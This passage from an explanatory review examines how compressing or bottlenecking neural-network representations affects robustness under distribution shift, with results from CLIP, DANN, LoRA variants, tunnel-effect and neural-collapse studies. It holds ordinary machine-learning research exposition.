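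A bottleneck can also speed up learning. In the simplest cow-and-camel example, an ordinarily trained model would eventually stop using the background, but very slowly. According to a theorem by Ahuja and colleagues, by the time a bottlenecked model has reduced its weight on the background to 0.1% of its weight on the shape, the ordinary model's ratio is still at least 9%.

### What an optimal representation needs

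Ruan and colleagues worked out exactly which representations are robust to covariate shift in an idealised setting. A designer chooses a representation, and someone else trains a classifier on it with unlimited data from one environment. Several classifiers may be optimal in that environment, and Ruan and colleagues assume that the trainer ends up with the one that performs worst in the environment where it is then used.

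"Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift" proves that a representation is optimal if and only if it contains what is needed to predict the answer in every environment and takes the same set of values in every environment. The frequencies of those values can differ.

Suppose a representation has one entry for the animal (dog or cat) and one for the style (photograph or sketch). A classifier trained only on photographs could learn to answer "dog" if the entries are dog and photograph, and "cat" otherwise. It would make no mistakes on photographs but would call every sketched dog a cat. If compression removes the style entry, the classifier can't make this mistake, because a sketched dog and a photographed dog then have the same representation.

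The designer has to know that style is what will change. Ruan and colleagues also proved that, without some knowledge of the deployment environment, no method can reliably beat a constant representation, which gives the same output for every input. For every environment in which a learned representation beats the constant one, there are many in which it does worse. They tested this on PACS, a set of images in four styles. A representation trained with a bottleneck on all four styles led to a worst-case score of −0.8, where 0 is perfect. When they left the test style out of the representation's training data, the score fell to −4.2.

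Captions can supply some of the missing knowledge. A photograph and a sketch of a dog tend to have similar captions, so a representation trained to match images with their captions keeps what the image shows and loses much of the style. CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, was trained this way on 400 million image-caption pairs. Ruan and colleagues propose that this explains its robustness, and suggest adding a bottleneck to remove the remaining style information.

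### The CLIP experiments

The researchers couldn't retrain CLIP from scratch, so they froze it and trained a small network on top of it. In one experiment, they trained this network on LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million image-caption pairs, with and without an entropy penalty. They then fitted a linear classifier to photographs from ImageNet and tested it, unchanged, on seven shifted datasets. The figures are accuracy in percent:

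| Model | ImageNet | Sketches | Artistic renditions | Average of seven shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.2 | 41.0 | 62.9 | 52.6 |
| Fine-tuned without a bottleneck | 73.8 | 37.0 | 58.1 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuned with a bottleneck | 74.2 | 38.9 | 60.8 | 51.3 |

Fine-tuning with the bottleneck beat fine-tuning without it on all seven sets and halved the average loss from fine-tuning, which was 2.6 points without the bottleneck. The gains were among the largest on sketches and artistic renditions, the kinds of shift that the theory describes. But both fine-tuned models were worse than the original, so the experiment doesn't show that a bottleneck makes CLIP more robust. Ruan and colleagues attribute the overall loss to training only the small added network and to the possibly lower quality of the LAION data. They expect a larger benefit from training the whole model with a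 bottleneck, but they did not test this.

A second experiment used DomainBed, a benchmark in which researchers train models on several environments and test them on a held-out one. Ruan and colleagues used five of its datasets and a bottleneck that penalises information about which environment an image came from. On the smaller of two CLIP models, adding the bottleneck to fine-tuning changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +2.0 points, with an average gain of about 1 point. This time the bottlenecked model also outperformed the original CLIP on every dataset. However, they chose training settings using accuracy on the test environment, which an engineer could not do before deployment.

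In the same experiment, the choice of pretrained model and access to the test environment mattered more than the bottleneck. Ruan and colleagues applied the same bottleneck to DINO, a model trained on images without captions. On DomainNet, the largest of the five datasets, DINO reached 33.6% accuracy, compared with 41.3% for an ordinary network trained without any bottleneck and 53.7% for the larger CLIP model with a bottleneck. They also trained a version of the larger CLIP model with access to the test environment. That version reached 66.7% on DomainNet. On Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs, it reached 76.5%, compared with 40.6% for the same model without that access. Access to the test environment therefore raised accuracy on Terra Incognita by 36 points, while the bottleneck raised it by about 4.

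### Failures that unlabelled data cannot reveal

Engineers often have some unlabeled data from deployment. Many methods use it to learn a domain-invariant representation, meaning one whose distribution is the same in training and deployment. A popular method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), trains a second network to predict from the representation whether an input came from training or deployment. The main network learns to classify the training data while making that prediction as hard as possible.

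A representation can pass both tests and still be useless. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give an example in which each input is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. The correct answer is 1 if the second number is positive and 0 otherwise. The two numbers always have opposite signs in training and the same sign in deployment.

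Suppose each input is two numbers and the model keeps only one. If it keeps the second, it can answer every input correctly in both training and deployment. If it keeps the first, it can answer 1 whenever that number is negative, which is right for every training input and wrong for every deployment input. Each number by itself is spread evenly between −1 and 1 in both settings, so both representations are perfectly invariant. They also have the same size and the same training error, and you can't tell which one is better from any amount of unlabelled deployment data.

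If we plot both numbers, the deployment inputs fall in two quarters of the square that contained no training inputs. An engineer who kept both numbers would see that the deployment inputs were unlike the training inputs, but not which number to trust. The bad summary removes this warning along with the information needed to get the right answer.

The example also shows that compression can turn a covariate shift in the full input into a concept shift in the compressed one. Here, negative values of the first number go with answer 1 in training and answer 0 in deployment.

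Johansson and colleagues proved a general bound that puts this risk into a separate term. The deployment error is at most the sum of three quantities:

- the training error, reweighted to reflect how common each representation is in deployment
- a penalty for representations that are common in deployment but rare in training
- the extra error in deployment caused by information that the representation has lost

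An engineer can estimate the first two without deployment labels, but not the third. The third is zero if the original input can be reconstructed from the representation, or if the lost information matters equally in training and deployment. Johansson and colleagues suggest training the model to both classify and reconstruct its input, which works against compression.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which making the representation invariant causes the classifier to fail. The training inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is 1 for those above −0.5 and 0 otherwise. The deployment inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is 1 for those below 1.5 and 0 otherwise. Answering 1 only for inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 is therefore always correct for both groups. Suppose the model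 adds 1 to the training inputs and subtracts 1 from the deployment inputs. Both groups are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the representation is perfectly invariant. But the correct answer is now 1 above 0.5 in training and 1 below 0.5 in deployment. Any classifier using this representation that is right about a value for one group is wrong about it for the other, so its error rates on the two groups always add up to 100%.

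Invariance also conflicts with accuracy when an answer is more common in one setting than in the other. If a representation has the same distribution in both settings, any classifier built on it will answer "yes" equally often in both. If "yes" is correct for 50% of the training cases and 10% of the deployment cases, the error rates in the two settings must add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar bound that also covers partly invariant representations, but it is looser, with a minimum of about 7% in this example.

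Their experiments were consistent with the conflict. They used DANN to adapt digit classifiers between three collections of handwritten and photographed digits, each with different digit frequencies. Accuracy on the new collection rose quickly for fewer than ten rounds of training and then slowly declined. Accuracy on the original collection kept improving, so the labelled data alone would not have revealed the decline.

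Johansson and colleagues tested a more extreme case by removing some digits from the deployment data. Every remaining digit still appeared in the training data, so an ordinarily trained model should still have worked. DANN did steadily worse as they removed more digits. But a new classifier trained on DANN's representation with deployment labels did almost as well as a model trained fully on deployment data, so the representation still held most of the information needed to tell the digits apart. The original classifier made errors because forcing the two distributions to match had placed some digits where it predicted others.

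Invariance can help a great deal when the shift is mainly in appearance. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier results on digits laid over colour photographs. Models trained only on plain digits scored above 55% on these images, and adding unlabelled overlaid digits to the training data raised this to above 80%. Models trained on labelled overlaid digits scored above 95%.

"Invariant" can also mean that the representation has the same distribution across domains within each class, or that the same classifier is best in every domain, as in IRM. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) gives the conditions under which different methods of this kind recover the stable part of the data, and examines when doing so makes predictions more robust. A designer therefore has to decide what kind of shift to expect before choosing a method.

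### Penalising or removing directions

Designers can also directly limit the number of directions a representation uses. A common method is to penalise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Du and colleagues used this penalty to limit a model's weights. If each row of the matrix is instead the representation of one input, each singular value measures how far the inputs spread along one direction. Singular values of (5, 0) and (4, 3) have the same sum of squares, 25, but their nuclear norms are 5 and 7. The penalty therefore favours the first representation, which uses only one direction.

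The training objective still rewards accuracy, so the model keeps a direction if it improves training predictions enough to outweigh the penalty for keeping it. The model could keep the grass in the cow photographs, because it is prominent and predictive. It would probably drop the reflective strip in the daytime pedestrian footage, because the strip adds little to its predictions until night.

An engineer can also reduce a weight matrix's rank after training by deleting its small singular components. As with principal components, the ranking depends only on size, not on what the model will need in deployment. Researchers have also proposed compressing a language model's hidden states as a defence against attempts to steer it.

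### Low-rank updates

Limiting how a model may change is different from limiting what it represents. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a standard way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. The engineer freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes

(W + αBA) × input

where α is a scaling factor. With a rank of 16, the update BA can change the layer's output along at most 16 directions. For a matrix of 1,024 by 768, it has 28,672 trainable numbers instead of 786,432. The layer's own representation can remain high-dimensional, because W is still there.

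Albert, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Higher Effective Rank in Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning using Khatri–Rao Product*, argue that this limit makes models less robust. They expect an update with few directions to overfit the dominant features of the training data. They also cite earlier work that links better generalisation to the smallest singular values being relatively large, which is a reason to be careful about deleting them. Their method, KRAdapter, builds the update from two small matrices in a way that allows full rank. For a 1,024 by 768 matrix, it needs 49,152 trainable parameters, about as many as rank-27 LoRA.

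They fine-tuned CLIP models on ImageNet and tested them on several shifted datasets. For the largest model, the results were:

| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average shifted accuracy (%) | Size of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 77.9 | 75.7 | – |
| LoRA | 83.7 | 75.9 | 7.4 |
| RandLoRA (full rank) | 82.9 | 75.4 | 21.2 |
| KRAdapter (full rank) | 84.7 | 78.8 | 5.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.5 | 78.6 | 1.9 |

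LoRA gained 5.8 points on ImageNet and almost nothing on the shifted data, whereas KRAdapter gained 6.8 and 3.1. But the two methods differed in more than rank. KRAdapter also changed the weights less, and Albert and colleagues note that others have linked small updates to better performance under shift. RandLoRA can also produce full-rank updates, though Albert and colleagues observe that such methods often have a low effective rank in practice. It made the largest changes and did slightly worse on shifted data than no fine-tuning. Update size does not fully explain the results either. On the smallest CLIP model, ordinary fine-tuning again made the smallest update, but its shifted accuracy was 58.9%, against 59.9% for KRAdapter and 58.2% for LoRA.

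Tests on language models gave mixed support. Albert and colleagues fine-tuned two models on multiple-choice questions and tested them on questions with only two possible answers. With Llama 3.1-8B, KRAdapter scored 64.7% and LoRA scored 55.6%. With Qwen2.5-7B, KRAdapter scored 70.8%, but DoRA, a variant of LoRA that treats the size and direction of the update separately, scored 70.6%. A method built on a low-rank update therefore gave much of the same benefit on that model.

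A low-rank update may also use its few directions badly. LoRA doesn't keep its directions distinct, so several may nearly coincide. StelLA, a recent alternative, keeps them at right angles. *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning on the Stiefel Manifold* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on Llama 2-7B, both at rank 16. The models were trained on elementary science questions and tested on other science questions, including chemistry and physics. Methods based on StelLA beat their LoRA counterparts on most of these shifted tests, although every method did clearly worse on chemistry and physics.

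The same comparison on unshifted data suggests that the structure of the update has a small effect by itself. Across six datasets, replacing LoRA with StelLA changed accuracy by about half a point at most. Tran and colleagues' new method trains four StelLA updates together and combines their predictions, which raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.4 points over a single update. It also made the model less overconfident. On one set of difficult science questions, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 28 to 18 percentage points.

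### Robot world models

A world model predicts how a robot's surroundings will change as the robot moves. Some world models predict a representation of the next image instead of the image itself, so they can discard unpredictable details such as the shimmer of leaves. Their training objective must prevent collapse, in which the model gives every image the same representation and so predicts it perfectly.

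*Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (Khan, 2026) uses a model that avoids collapse by spreading its representations evenly over all 192 directions, the opposite of what a low-rank penalty does. Khan added a term that pulls the representation of each colour image towards that of a depth map of the same scene, which contains the shapes and distances but little of the lighting and colour. The added term guides what the representation contains without reducing how many directions it uses.

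Khan trained the model on about 31,000 frames from a farm robot and tested it on a benchmark with a different robot in simulated environments. One test measured how much higher the model's surprise was for impossible changes, such as a sudden jump in position, than for normal ones. On the benchmark, this gap rose from 0.035 to 0.099, and the similarity between the model's prediction 20 steps ahead and the real outcome rose from 0.46 to 0.54. On the farm data, the similarity at 10 steps fell slightly, from 0.903 to 0.890.

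Khan also gave the new model's predictor extra capacity during training, because he expected a weak predictor to push the representation towards being too simple. The comparison with the old model does not separate the two changes, so some of the gain may have come from loosening a bottleneck.

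## Do networks that compress their own features cope worse with new data?

Ordinary training often compresses a network's later layers into a low-dimensional representation, even when the network has no built-in bottleneck. Image classifiers that compress more tend to do worse on classes they weren't trained on. The evidence is weaker for familiar classes that only look different, and it is unclear whether the compression itself causes the failures.

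### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained image classifiers of three designs. One of their training sets was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as ships and horses. To measure what each layer contributes, they froze each trained network and fitted a linear probe to each layer's representation.

In VGG-19, a 19-layer image network, the probes reached 95% of the network's final accuracy by layer 7. Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers up to this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. In ResNet-34, a 34-layer network, the tunnel began at layer 20. With a threshold of 98% instead of 95%, it began at layer 29, so the length of a tunnel can depend heavily on the threshold.

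The tunnel layers compress the representation. The researchers measured this by numerical rank, the number of principal components whose variance is above a thousandth of the largest. For example, variances of 100, 5, 0.2 and 0.05 give a numerical rank of 3, although the participation ratio is only about 1.1. In the tunnels of the simpler networks trained on CIFAR-10, the numerical rank fell to about 10, the number of classes, but it stayed higher in ResNets. In VGG-19, images of the same class also moved closer together through the tunnel, while the centres of different classes moved apart.

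Masarczyk and colleagues trained new probes at every layer to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset that shares no classes with CIFAR-10. In most experiments, accuracy on the new classes peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then declined, roughly in step with the numerical rank. Accuracy on the original classes did not decline, so testing only those classes would not reveal the problem.

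In other experiments, the tunnel in VGG-19 formed early, with the numerical rank of the deeper layers collapsing within the first 75 training steps and staying low. In plain fully connected networks, the tunnel began at the fourth layer whatever the depth, so adding layers only lengthened the tunnel. The tunnel layers' weights changed little during training, but resetting them to their starting values badly reduced accuracy, so the network still depended on those small changes.

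### Neural collapse

Neural collapse, in which the representations of each class become nearly identical, is the extreme form of this compression. As each class shrinks towards its average, the class averages also spread out until they are equally far apart. Researchers track the shrinking by comparing the variance within classes to the variance between them. One common score, NC1, works like this when there is only one direction:

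(variance within classes / variance between classes) / number of classes

With two classes centred at −2 and 2, the variance between classes is 4. The score is 0.125 if the variance within each class is 1, and 0.00125 if that variance shrinks to 0.01. With more directions, the score sums these ratios over the directions that separate the classes.

Collapse does not hurt performance on the training task, but it may remove distinctions that a later task needs. Suppose a network learns only to separate animals from vehicles. The training objective does not reward representing cats and dogs differently. After complete collapse, every animal in the training data has the same representation, so no probe could tell the cats from the dogs. Whether collapse also makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect is a separate question.

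Compression tends to accompany better performance on data from the training distribution. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites Ansuini and colleagues (2019), who found that intrinsic dimension rises in the early layers of image networks and falls in the later ones, and that networks with a lower dimension in their late layers generalised better. Chou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Galanti, György and Hutter, which found that collapse can carry over to new classes if the network trained on enough classes with enough examples. Images of a new class then cluster together too, so a probe can easily separate them from other classes. The harm from collapse may therefore depend on how varied the training data are.

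### When tunnels form and when they don't

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, used 8,604 linear probes on 64 networks to test this dependence. Most of the networks were trained on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, at resolutions from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels. The rest were trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The researchers probed every layer on eight datasets of other images.

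Harun and colleagues changed the definition of a tunnel because accuracy on the original classes can be a poor guide to where accuracy on new data starts to fall. In one network, probes for the original classes reached 95% of final accuracy at layer 14, but accuracy on new datasets had been falling since layer 9. Their measure instead divides the accuracy of a probe on the last layer before the classifier by that of a probe on the best layer. If the best layer reaches 60% on a new dataset and the last one reaches 45%, the network retains 75% of its performance.

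By this measure, 39 of the 64 networks had strong tunnels, retaining less than 80%. Thirteen had medium tunnels, eight had weak ones, and four had essentially none. The paired comparisons below show how design choices changed the average percentage retained:

| Comparison | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation vs random crops and flips of the training images | 64.3 | 78.4 |
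| 11 layers vs 17 layers (VGG design) | 89.2 | 69.4 |
| Early pooling, which shrinks the image inside the network, vs no early pooling | 64.9 | 84.4 |
| First filter 3 pixels wide (VGG, 17 layers) vs 7 pixels wide (ResNet-18) | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| 75 parameters per training image (VGG, 11 layers) vs 168 (ResNet-34) | 87.2 | 62.8 |

The last two rows each compare networks that differ in several ways, so they do not isolate the effect of the filter or the number of parameters. Harun and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the results and found that the number of training classes mattered most for the percentage retained, followed by augmentation. The number of parameters per image played a minor role.

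Masarczyk and colleagues had already found that tunnels were shorter with more classes. Harun and colleagues varied the number of classes and the amount of data separately. Networks trained on 10,000 images from 100 classes had much weaker tunnels than those trained on 10,000 images from ten classes. Raising the number of images per class from 100 to 700, with 100 classes in each case, had a relatively small effect.

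A network that performs poorly at every layer can still score close to 100% on the percentage retained, so a second measure multiplies accuracy on the original classes by accuracy on the new datasets, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from each. Raising the training resolution from 32 to 224 pixels had a large effect on this second measure but a small effect on the percentage retained.

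Harun and colleagues also tested eight widely used networks pretrained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50 models had weak ones. Their revised hypothesis is that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data and, with enough diversity, fills the whole network. Every network they trained on CIFAR had a tunnel, so results from these small datasets may exaggerate the problem for deployed models.

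The later layers may also learn more than the tunnel hypothesis implies. Harun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 50 classes and then on 50 others, saving a copy after each stage. When they replaced the first copy's later layers with the second copy's, accuracy on the first 50 classes fell from 64% to 38% at low resolution. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, Masarczyk and colleagues had found that swapping the later layers did not reduce accuracy.

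### Reading an earlier layer

If a network's last layers discard useful information, the classifier can be placed on an earlier layer. Uselis and Oh (2025) tried this in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, on shifts that keep the same classes. They froze publicly available networks and trained a linear classifier at each layer. Some classifiers used labelled data from the shifted distribution, and others used only training data.

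Earlier layers helped most when the mix of groups in the data changed. In Waterbirds, for example, most training photographs show water birds against water and land birds against land, so a classifier can rely on the background. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles worst. The table gives this score, in percent, for classifiers that learned only from training data. CelebA contains celebrity faces, and MultiCelebA is a version with several spurious patterns at once.

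| Dataset | Last layer | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 56.0 | 82.0 |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8 | 46.0 |

Gains were smaller for other shifts. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise and similar corruption, the best earlier layer beat the last by 2 to 5 percentage points. On two sets of natural and stylised images based on ImageNet, the average gain was below 1 point. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, also gained less than ResNets when the classifiers learned from a lot of shifted data. Their changes ranged from −0.2 to +1.3 points, compared with +1.6 to +16.8 for ResNets.

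Uselis and Oh chose the best layer using labelled examples from the shifted distribution, even for classifiers that were not trained on such examples. An engineer without labelled deployment data could not repeat that choice exactly. The best layer also varied between datasets, although the second-to-last layer consistently beat the last one in their ResNet experiments.

The Waterbirds results also show that the last layer can hold almost all the information needed to identify the birds and still give poor results if the classifier learned only from training data. With a classifier fitted to shifted data, the last layer reached 93.9% and the layer before it 94.0%. With one fitted only to training data, they reached 79.4% and 86.7%. An engineer with some shifted data could fix this by retraining the classifier, which would not work if the network had discarded the information.

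Uselis and Oh suggest that the last layer reacts more strongly to a shift than earlier layers do. They compared the average distance between training and test images of the same group with the average distance among the training images. In CelebA and MultiCelebA, test images from rare groups lay unusually far from the training images at the last layer, but much less so at earlier layers.

### Predicting transfer from the training classes

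All these tests require data from outside the training distribution, which an engineer choosing between models may not have. Chou and colleagues asked whether measurements on the original classes alone could predict how a network would handle new ones.

Chou and colleagues trained networks of five designs from scratch on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the optimiser and the random seed. Every network exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images and reached between 88% and 95% on the test images. They then froze the networks and trained new probes on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Networks with nearly the same CIFAR-10 accuracy could differ widely on the new classes, and CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted these differences only weakly.

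Two geometric measures did much better. Both describe the cloud of points that each class forms in the last layer before the classifier:

- Effective manifold dimension is roughly the number of directions in which a class's points vary, with more weight on the points that matter for telling classes apart.
- Effective utility is a number from 0 to 1. It falls when a class's cloud shrinks without the classes becoming easier to separate, and it approaches 0 if every class collapses to a point.

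The measures come from a formula for how easily a linear classifier can separate the classes. Let N be the smallest number of random directions onto which one can project the representation and still separate the classes at least half the time. Then

N = (number of classes × dimension) / (utility × (1 + 1/radius²))

where the radius is the spread of a class's cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. With two classes, a dimension of 10, a utility of 0.9 and a radius of 1, N is about 11. If the dimension falls to 5, N falls to about 5.6. A lower dimension therefore makes the training classes easier to separate, yet among these networks it went with worse accuracy on new classes.

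The result held for ResNets of three depths, both optimisers and both sets of new classes. The ordinary participation ratio, computed within each class, was also a strong predictor. Numerical rank worked in most settings but failed in a few, and the neural collapse score was less consistent. Chou and colleagues interpret low dimension and low utility as signs of overspecialisation, in which a network relies on a few features that suit its training classes.

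They then tested the idea on 20 ImageNet designs from the PyTorch software library, which offers two sets of trained weights for each. The second set, v2, always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues predicted that whichever set had the higher dimension and utility would do better on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. They trained a new probe for each dataset. Three of the designs show how the results varied (accuracies in percent):

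| Design | Weights | Dimension | Utility | ImageNet | Flowers | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet_Y 1.6GF | v1 | 11.06 | 0.933 | 77.95 | 87.46 | 42.75 |
| RegNet_Y 1.6GF | v2 | 8.60 | 0.909 | 80.88 | 79.46 | 25.86 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | v1 | 9.19 | 0.914 | 78.47 | 81.14 | 27.64 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | v2 | 10.59 | 0.925 | 81.60 | 82.29 | 28.03 |
| ViT-H/14 | v1 | 9.89 | 0.946 | 85.71 | 99.64 | 46.91 |
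| ViT-H/14 | v2 | 8.32 | 0.907 | 88.55 | 99.64 | 55.17 |

For RegNet_Y 1.6GF, choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have meant losing almost 17 points on aircraft. Across all the designs for which the two measures agreed, the predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), compared with 37% for choosing by ImageNet accuracy.

The 37% seems to cover all 20 designs. On the same 126 comparisons as the geometric measures, the ImageNet rule was right about 40 times, or 32%. But the gap is less impressive than it looks, because the measures favoured v1 in 13 of the 14 designs they could decide. Always picking v1 would have been right 85 times, only seven fewer than the measures. Eight of the 14 designs also belong to one family, RegNet. The results show clearly that higher ImageNet accuracy can come with worse transfer, but they are weaker evidence that the measures can generally tell good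 weights from bad.

Vision transformers were the main exception. The predictions were right in 80 of 99 comparisons for the other designs but in only 12 of 27 for the three transformers. For ViT-H/14, the lower-dimensional v2 weights did better on seven of the nine datasets, tied on one and did worse on one.

The relationship also holds only among networks that have learned their original task about equally well. Networks with random, untrained weights have a very high dimension and generalise badly. The relationship does not extend to corrupted images of the original classes, such as noisy, pixelated or unusually bright ones. For those, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, although it sometimes failed too. When Chou and colleagues let the whole network keep learning on the new data instead of training only a probe, the v1 and v2 weights performed about equally well.

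### Networks that ignore features they have

A network may also rely on a few directions in its input even though others are useful. Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn only the simplest sufficient features. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise definition of this bias for the case where those features span few directions.

Let P be a projection onto k directions of the input, with k much smaller than the total, and let the "rest" be everything orthogonal to them. A model has low-dimensional simplicity bias if two conditions hold:

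- If we replace the rest of one input with the rest of another, the model's prediction almost never changes.
- A new model that sees only the rest can be almost as accurate as the original.

The first condition means that the model uses only the k directions. The second means that it ignores useful evidence.

Morwani and colleagues proved that networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width can ignore features that identify the class perfectly. Suppose each input has two numbers that are independent once we know the class. The first is at least 1 for positive examples and at most −1 for negative ones. The second is near 0 for negative examples and near −1 or 1 for positive ones. Either number identifies the class perfectly, but the second requires two thresholds instead of one. According to the theorem, if training converges, the network depends only on the first number, no matter how many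 features like the second we add. If the first number of a positive example then shifts to −0.5 in deployment, the network misclassifies it, although the second number still identifies the class correctly.

The proof assumes that exactly one feature can separate the classes with a single threshold and that the features are independent within each class. The main theorem also assumes starting weights on a scale that lets the network learn features. When the weights barely move from their starting values during training, the researchers proved a similar result for a more specialised dataset.

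They tested the definition on real images by giving a small network the 2,048 features that a pretrained ResNet-50 computes for each image. The table shows the results, with percentages in the last four columns. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Directions in P | Predictions that change when we swap the rest | Predictions that change when we swap P | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy of a new model that sees only the rest |
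|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 150 | 13.1 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 69.6 |
| Imagenette | 10 | 12.0 | 89.9 | 79.7 | 71.9 |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 6.8 | 36.0 | 90.3 | 89.9 |

On Waterbirds, the small network relied almost entirely on 3 of 2,048 directions, even though the other 2,045 supported nearly the same accuracy. The pretrained representation still contained the unused evidence, so the problem was not in the representation.

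Morwani and colleagues propose a remedy called OrthoP. It trains one model, projects the directions that model relies on out of the data, trains a second model on what is left, and averages the two models' outputs. This made the two models' mistakes overlap less. When two models were trained independently on Waterbirds, the less accurate one correctly classified only about 3% of the images that the more accurate one got wrong. With OrthoP, the figure was about 15%. The combined model also held up better when Morwani and colleagues added random noise to the features. They did not show that it copes better with new backgrounds or new classes, the failures that simplicity bias is supposed to explain.

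In networks whose weights barely moved from their starting values, the first layer's weight matrix kept a high rank throughout training. Morwani and colleagues still found that a few directions controlled these networks' predictions. Measuring only the rank can therefore miss a network's reliance on very few features.

### Does compression cause the failures?

Two studies from 2026 show how hard it is to infer cause from measurements of dimension. In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) compared 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers and found that those with a higher participation ratio in their final representation were more accurate. The correlation was 0.67 after adjusting for the number of parameters, and 0.75 when the participation ratio was measured on CIFAR-10 images instead.

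This seems to support the findings of Chou and colleagues, but they measured variation within each class, while Yadav measured all classes together. The two measures can move in opposite directions. In a network with 1,000 classes and complete neural collapse, the variation within each class is zero, but the class centres could still spread over as many as 999 directions, making the overall dimension high.

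The sign of the correlation also changed with the task. Among eight language models that Yadav fine-tuned to label sentences as positive or negative, those with lower participation ratios tended to be more accurate (correlation −0.96). BERT-tiny had a ratio of 4.43 and an accuracy of 83.5%, while ELECTRA-base had a ratio of 1.27 and an accuracy of 95.3%. A two-class task needs only one direction, so a good representation of it may well have a ratio near 1.

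Yadav describes two further experiments as causal evidence. In the first, adding random noise to the final representations of three image classifiers raised the participation ratio and reduced accuracy. In a ResNet-18, the ratio rose from 9.8 to about 229 and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. In a DenseNet-121, the ratio rose by 666 and accuracy fell by 76 points. But noise directly damages the information in a representation, so this experiment can't show that the change in dimension caused the loss of accuracy. It does show that raising the dimension doesn't by itself protect accuracy.

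The second experiment projected the ResNet-18 representations onto their top principal components. Keeping 9 of the 512 components lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.05 points, but keeping 8 lowered it by 3 points and keeping 7 lowered it by 5. We would expect this from neural collapse, since ten class centres span at most nine directions. The remaining directions did little for the original ten classes, but Yadav tested accuracy only on CIFAR-10, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have helped with new classes.

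Nahass, Fleishaker and colleagues (2026), in *SEEC*, measured both dimension and usefulness after a real shift. They trained networks without labels on up to a million photographs of eyes, cropped from public face collections, and compared three training objectives. They reported the participation ratio as a share of the available dimensions. For the best models trained with LeJEPA, an objective that encourages the representation to use all its directions evenly, the results were:

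| Network | Similar photographs | Higher-resolution photographs | Clinical photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Two networks that looked equally rich on familiar data therefore differed by almost a factor of four on clinical photographs. Measuring dimension on training data would not have revealed this difference.

ResNet-101 kept more of its dimensions than ViT-B but was less useful. Nahass and colleagues trained probes to locate points such as the corners of the eye on one face collection and tested them on another. The LeJEPA version of ViT-B had an average error of 4.42 pixels, compared with 5.16 for ResNet-101. ViT-B also identified eye diseases more accurately, at 88% against 83%. Across the three objectives, LeJEPA always gave the highest effective rank, but a different objective gave the lowest error in locating points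 for each network. One weakness is that the researchers measured rank in a small output layer used only for pretraining, while their probes used the representation before it.

Changing the dimension of a network's features while holding everything else fixed would give stronger evidence, but this is difficult. The v1 and v2 weights that Chou and colleagues compared came from different training recipes, which could affect dimension and transfer separately. Harun and colleagues changed one variable at a time and found that more varied training data reduces the loss in later layers. But varied data may also teach a network more features, and the higher dimension could be a by-product. Earlier work that trained image and video classifiers with a penalty to keep their features diverse comes closer to a direct intervention, although the penalty can also change which features a network learns.

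Compression may help up to a point and then hurt. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) analyses a simplified model of pretraining followed by a linear probe, and finds that an intermediate number of dimensions gives a lower error than the full number over a broad range of conditions. The error formula has one term for signal that the representation misses and another for signal that leaks outside the right direction. If real networks also have a best size somewhere in the middle, adding dimensions will help networks below that size and hurt networks above it, so studies of the two groups will reach opposite conclusions.

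## Does a low-rank summary of a network predict what it does in new settings?

Researchers also reduce representations to find out how a network works. They project its internals onto a few directions, study the simpler version, and assume that what they learn applies to the original. This only works if the simpler version is faithful, meaning that it gives the same outputs as the original, even when the original is wrong.

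Some projections of small transformers have matched the original model almost perfectly on familiar inputs but behaved differently from it on new ones. Tests on large language models have found similar failures with other kinds of simplification.

### Simplifying an attention head

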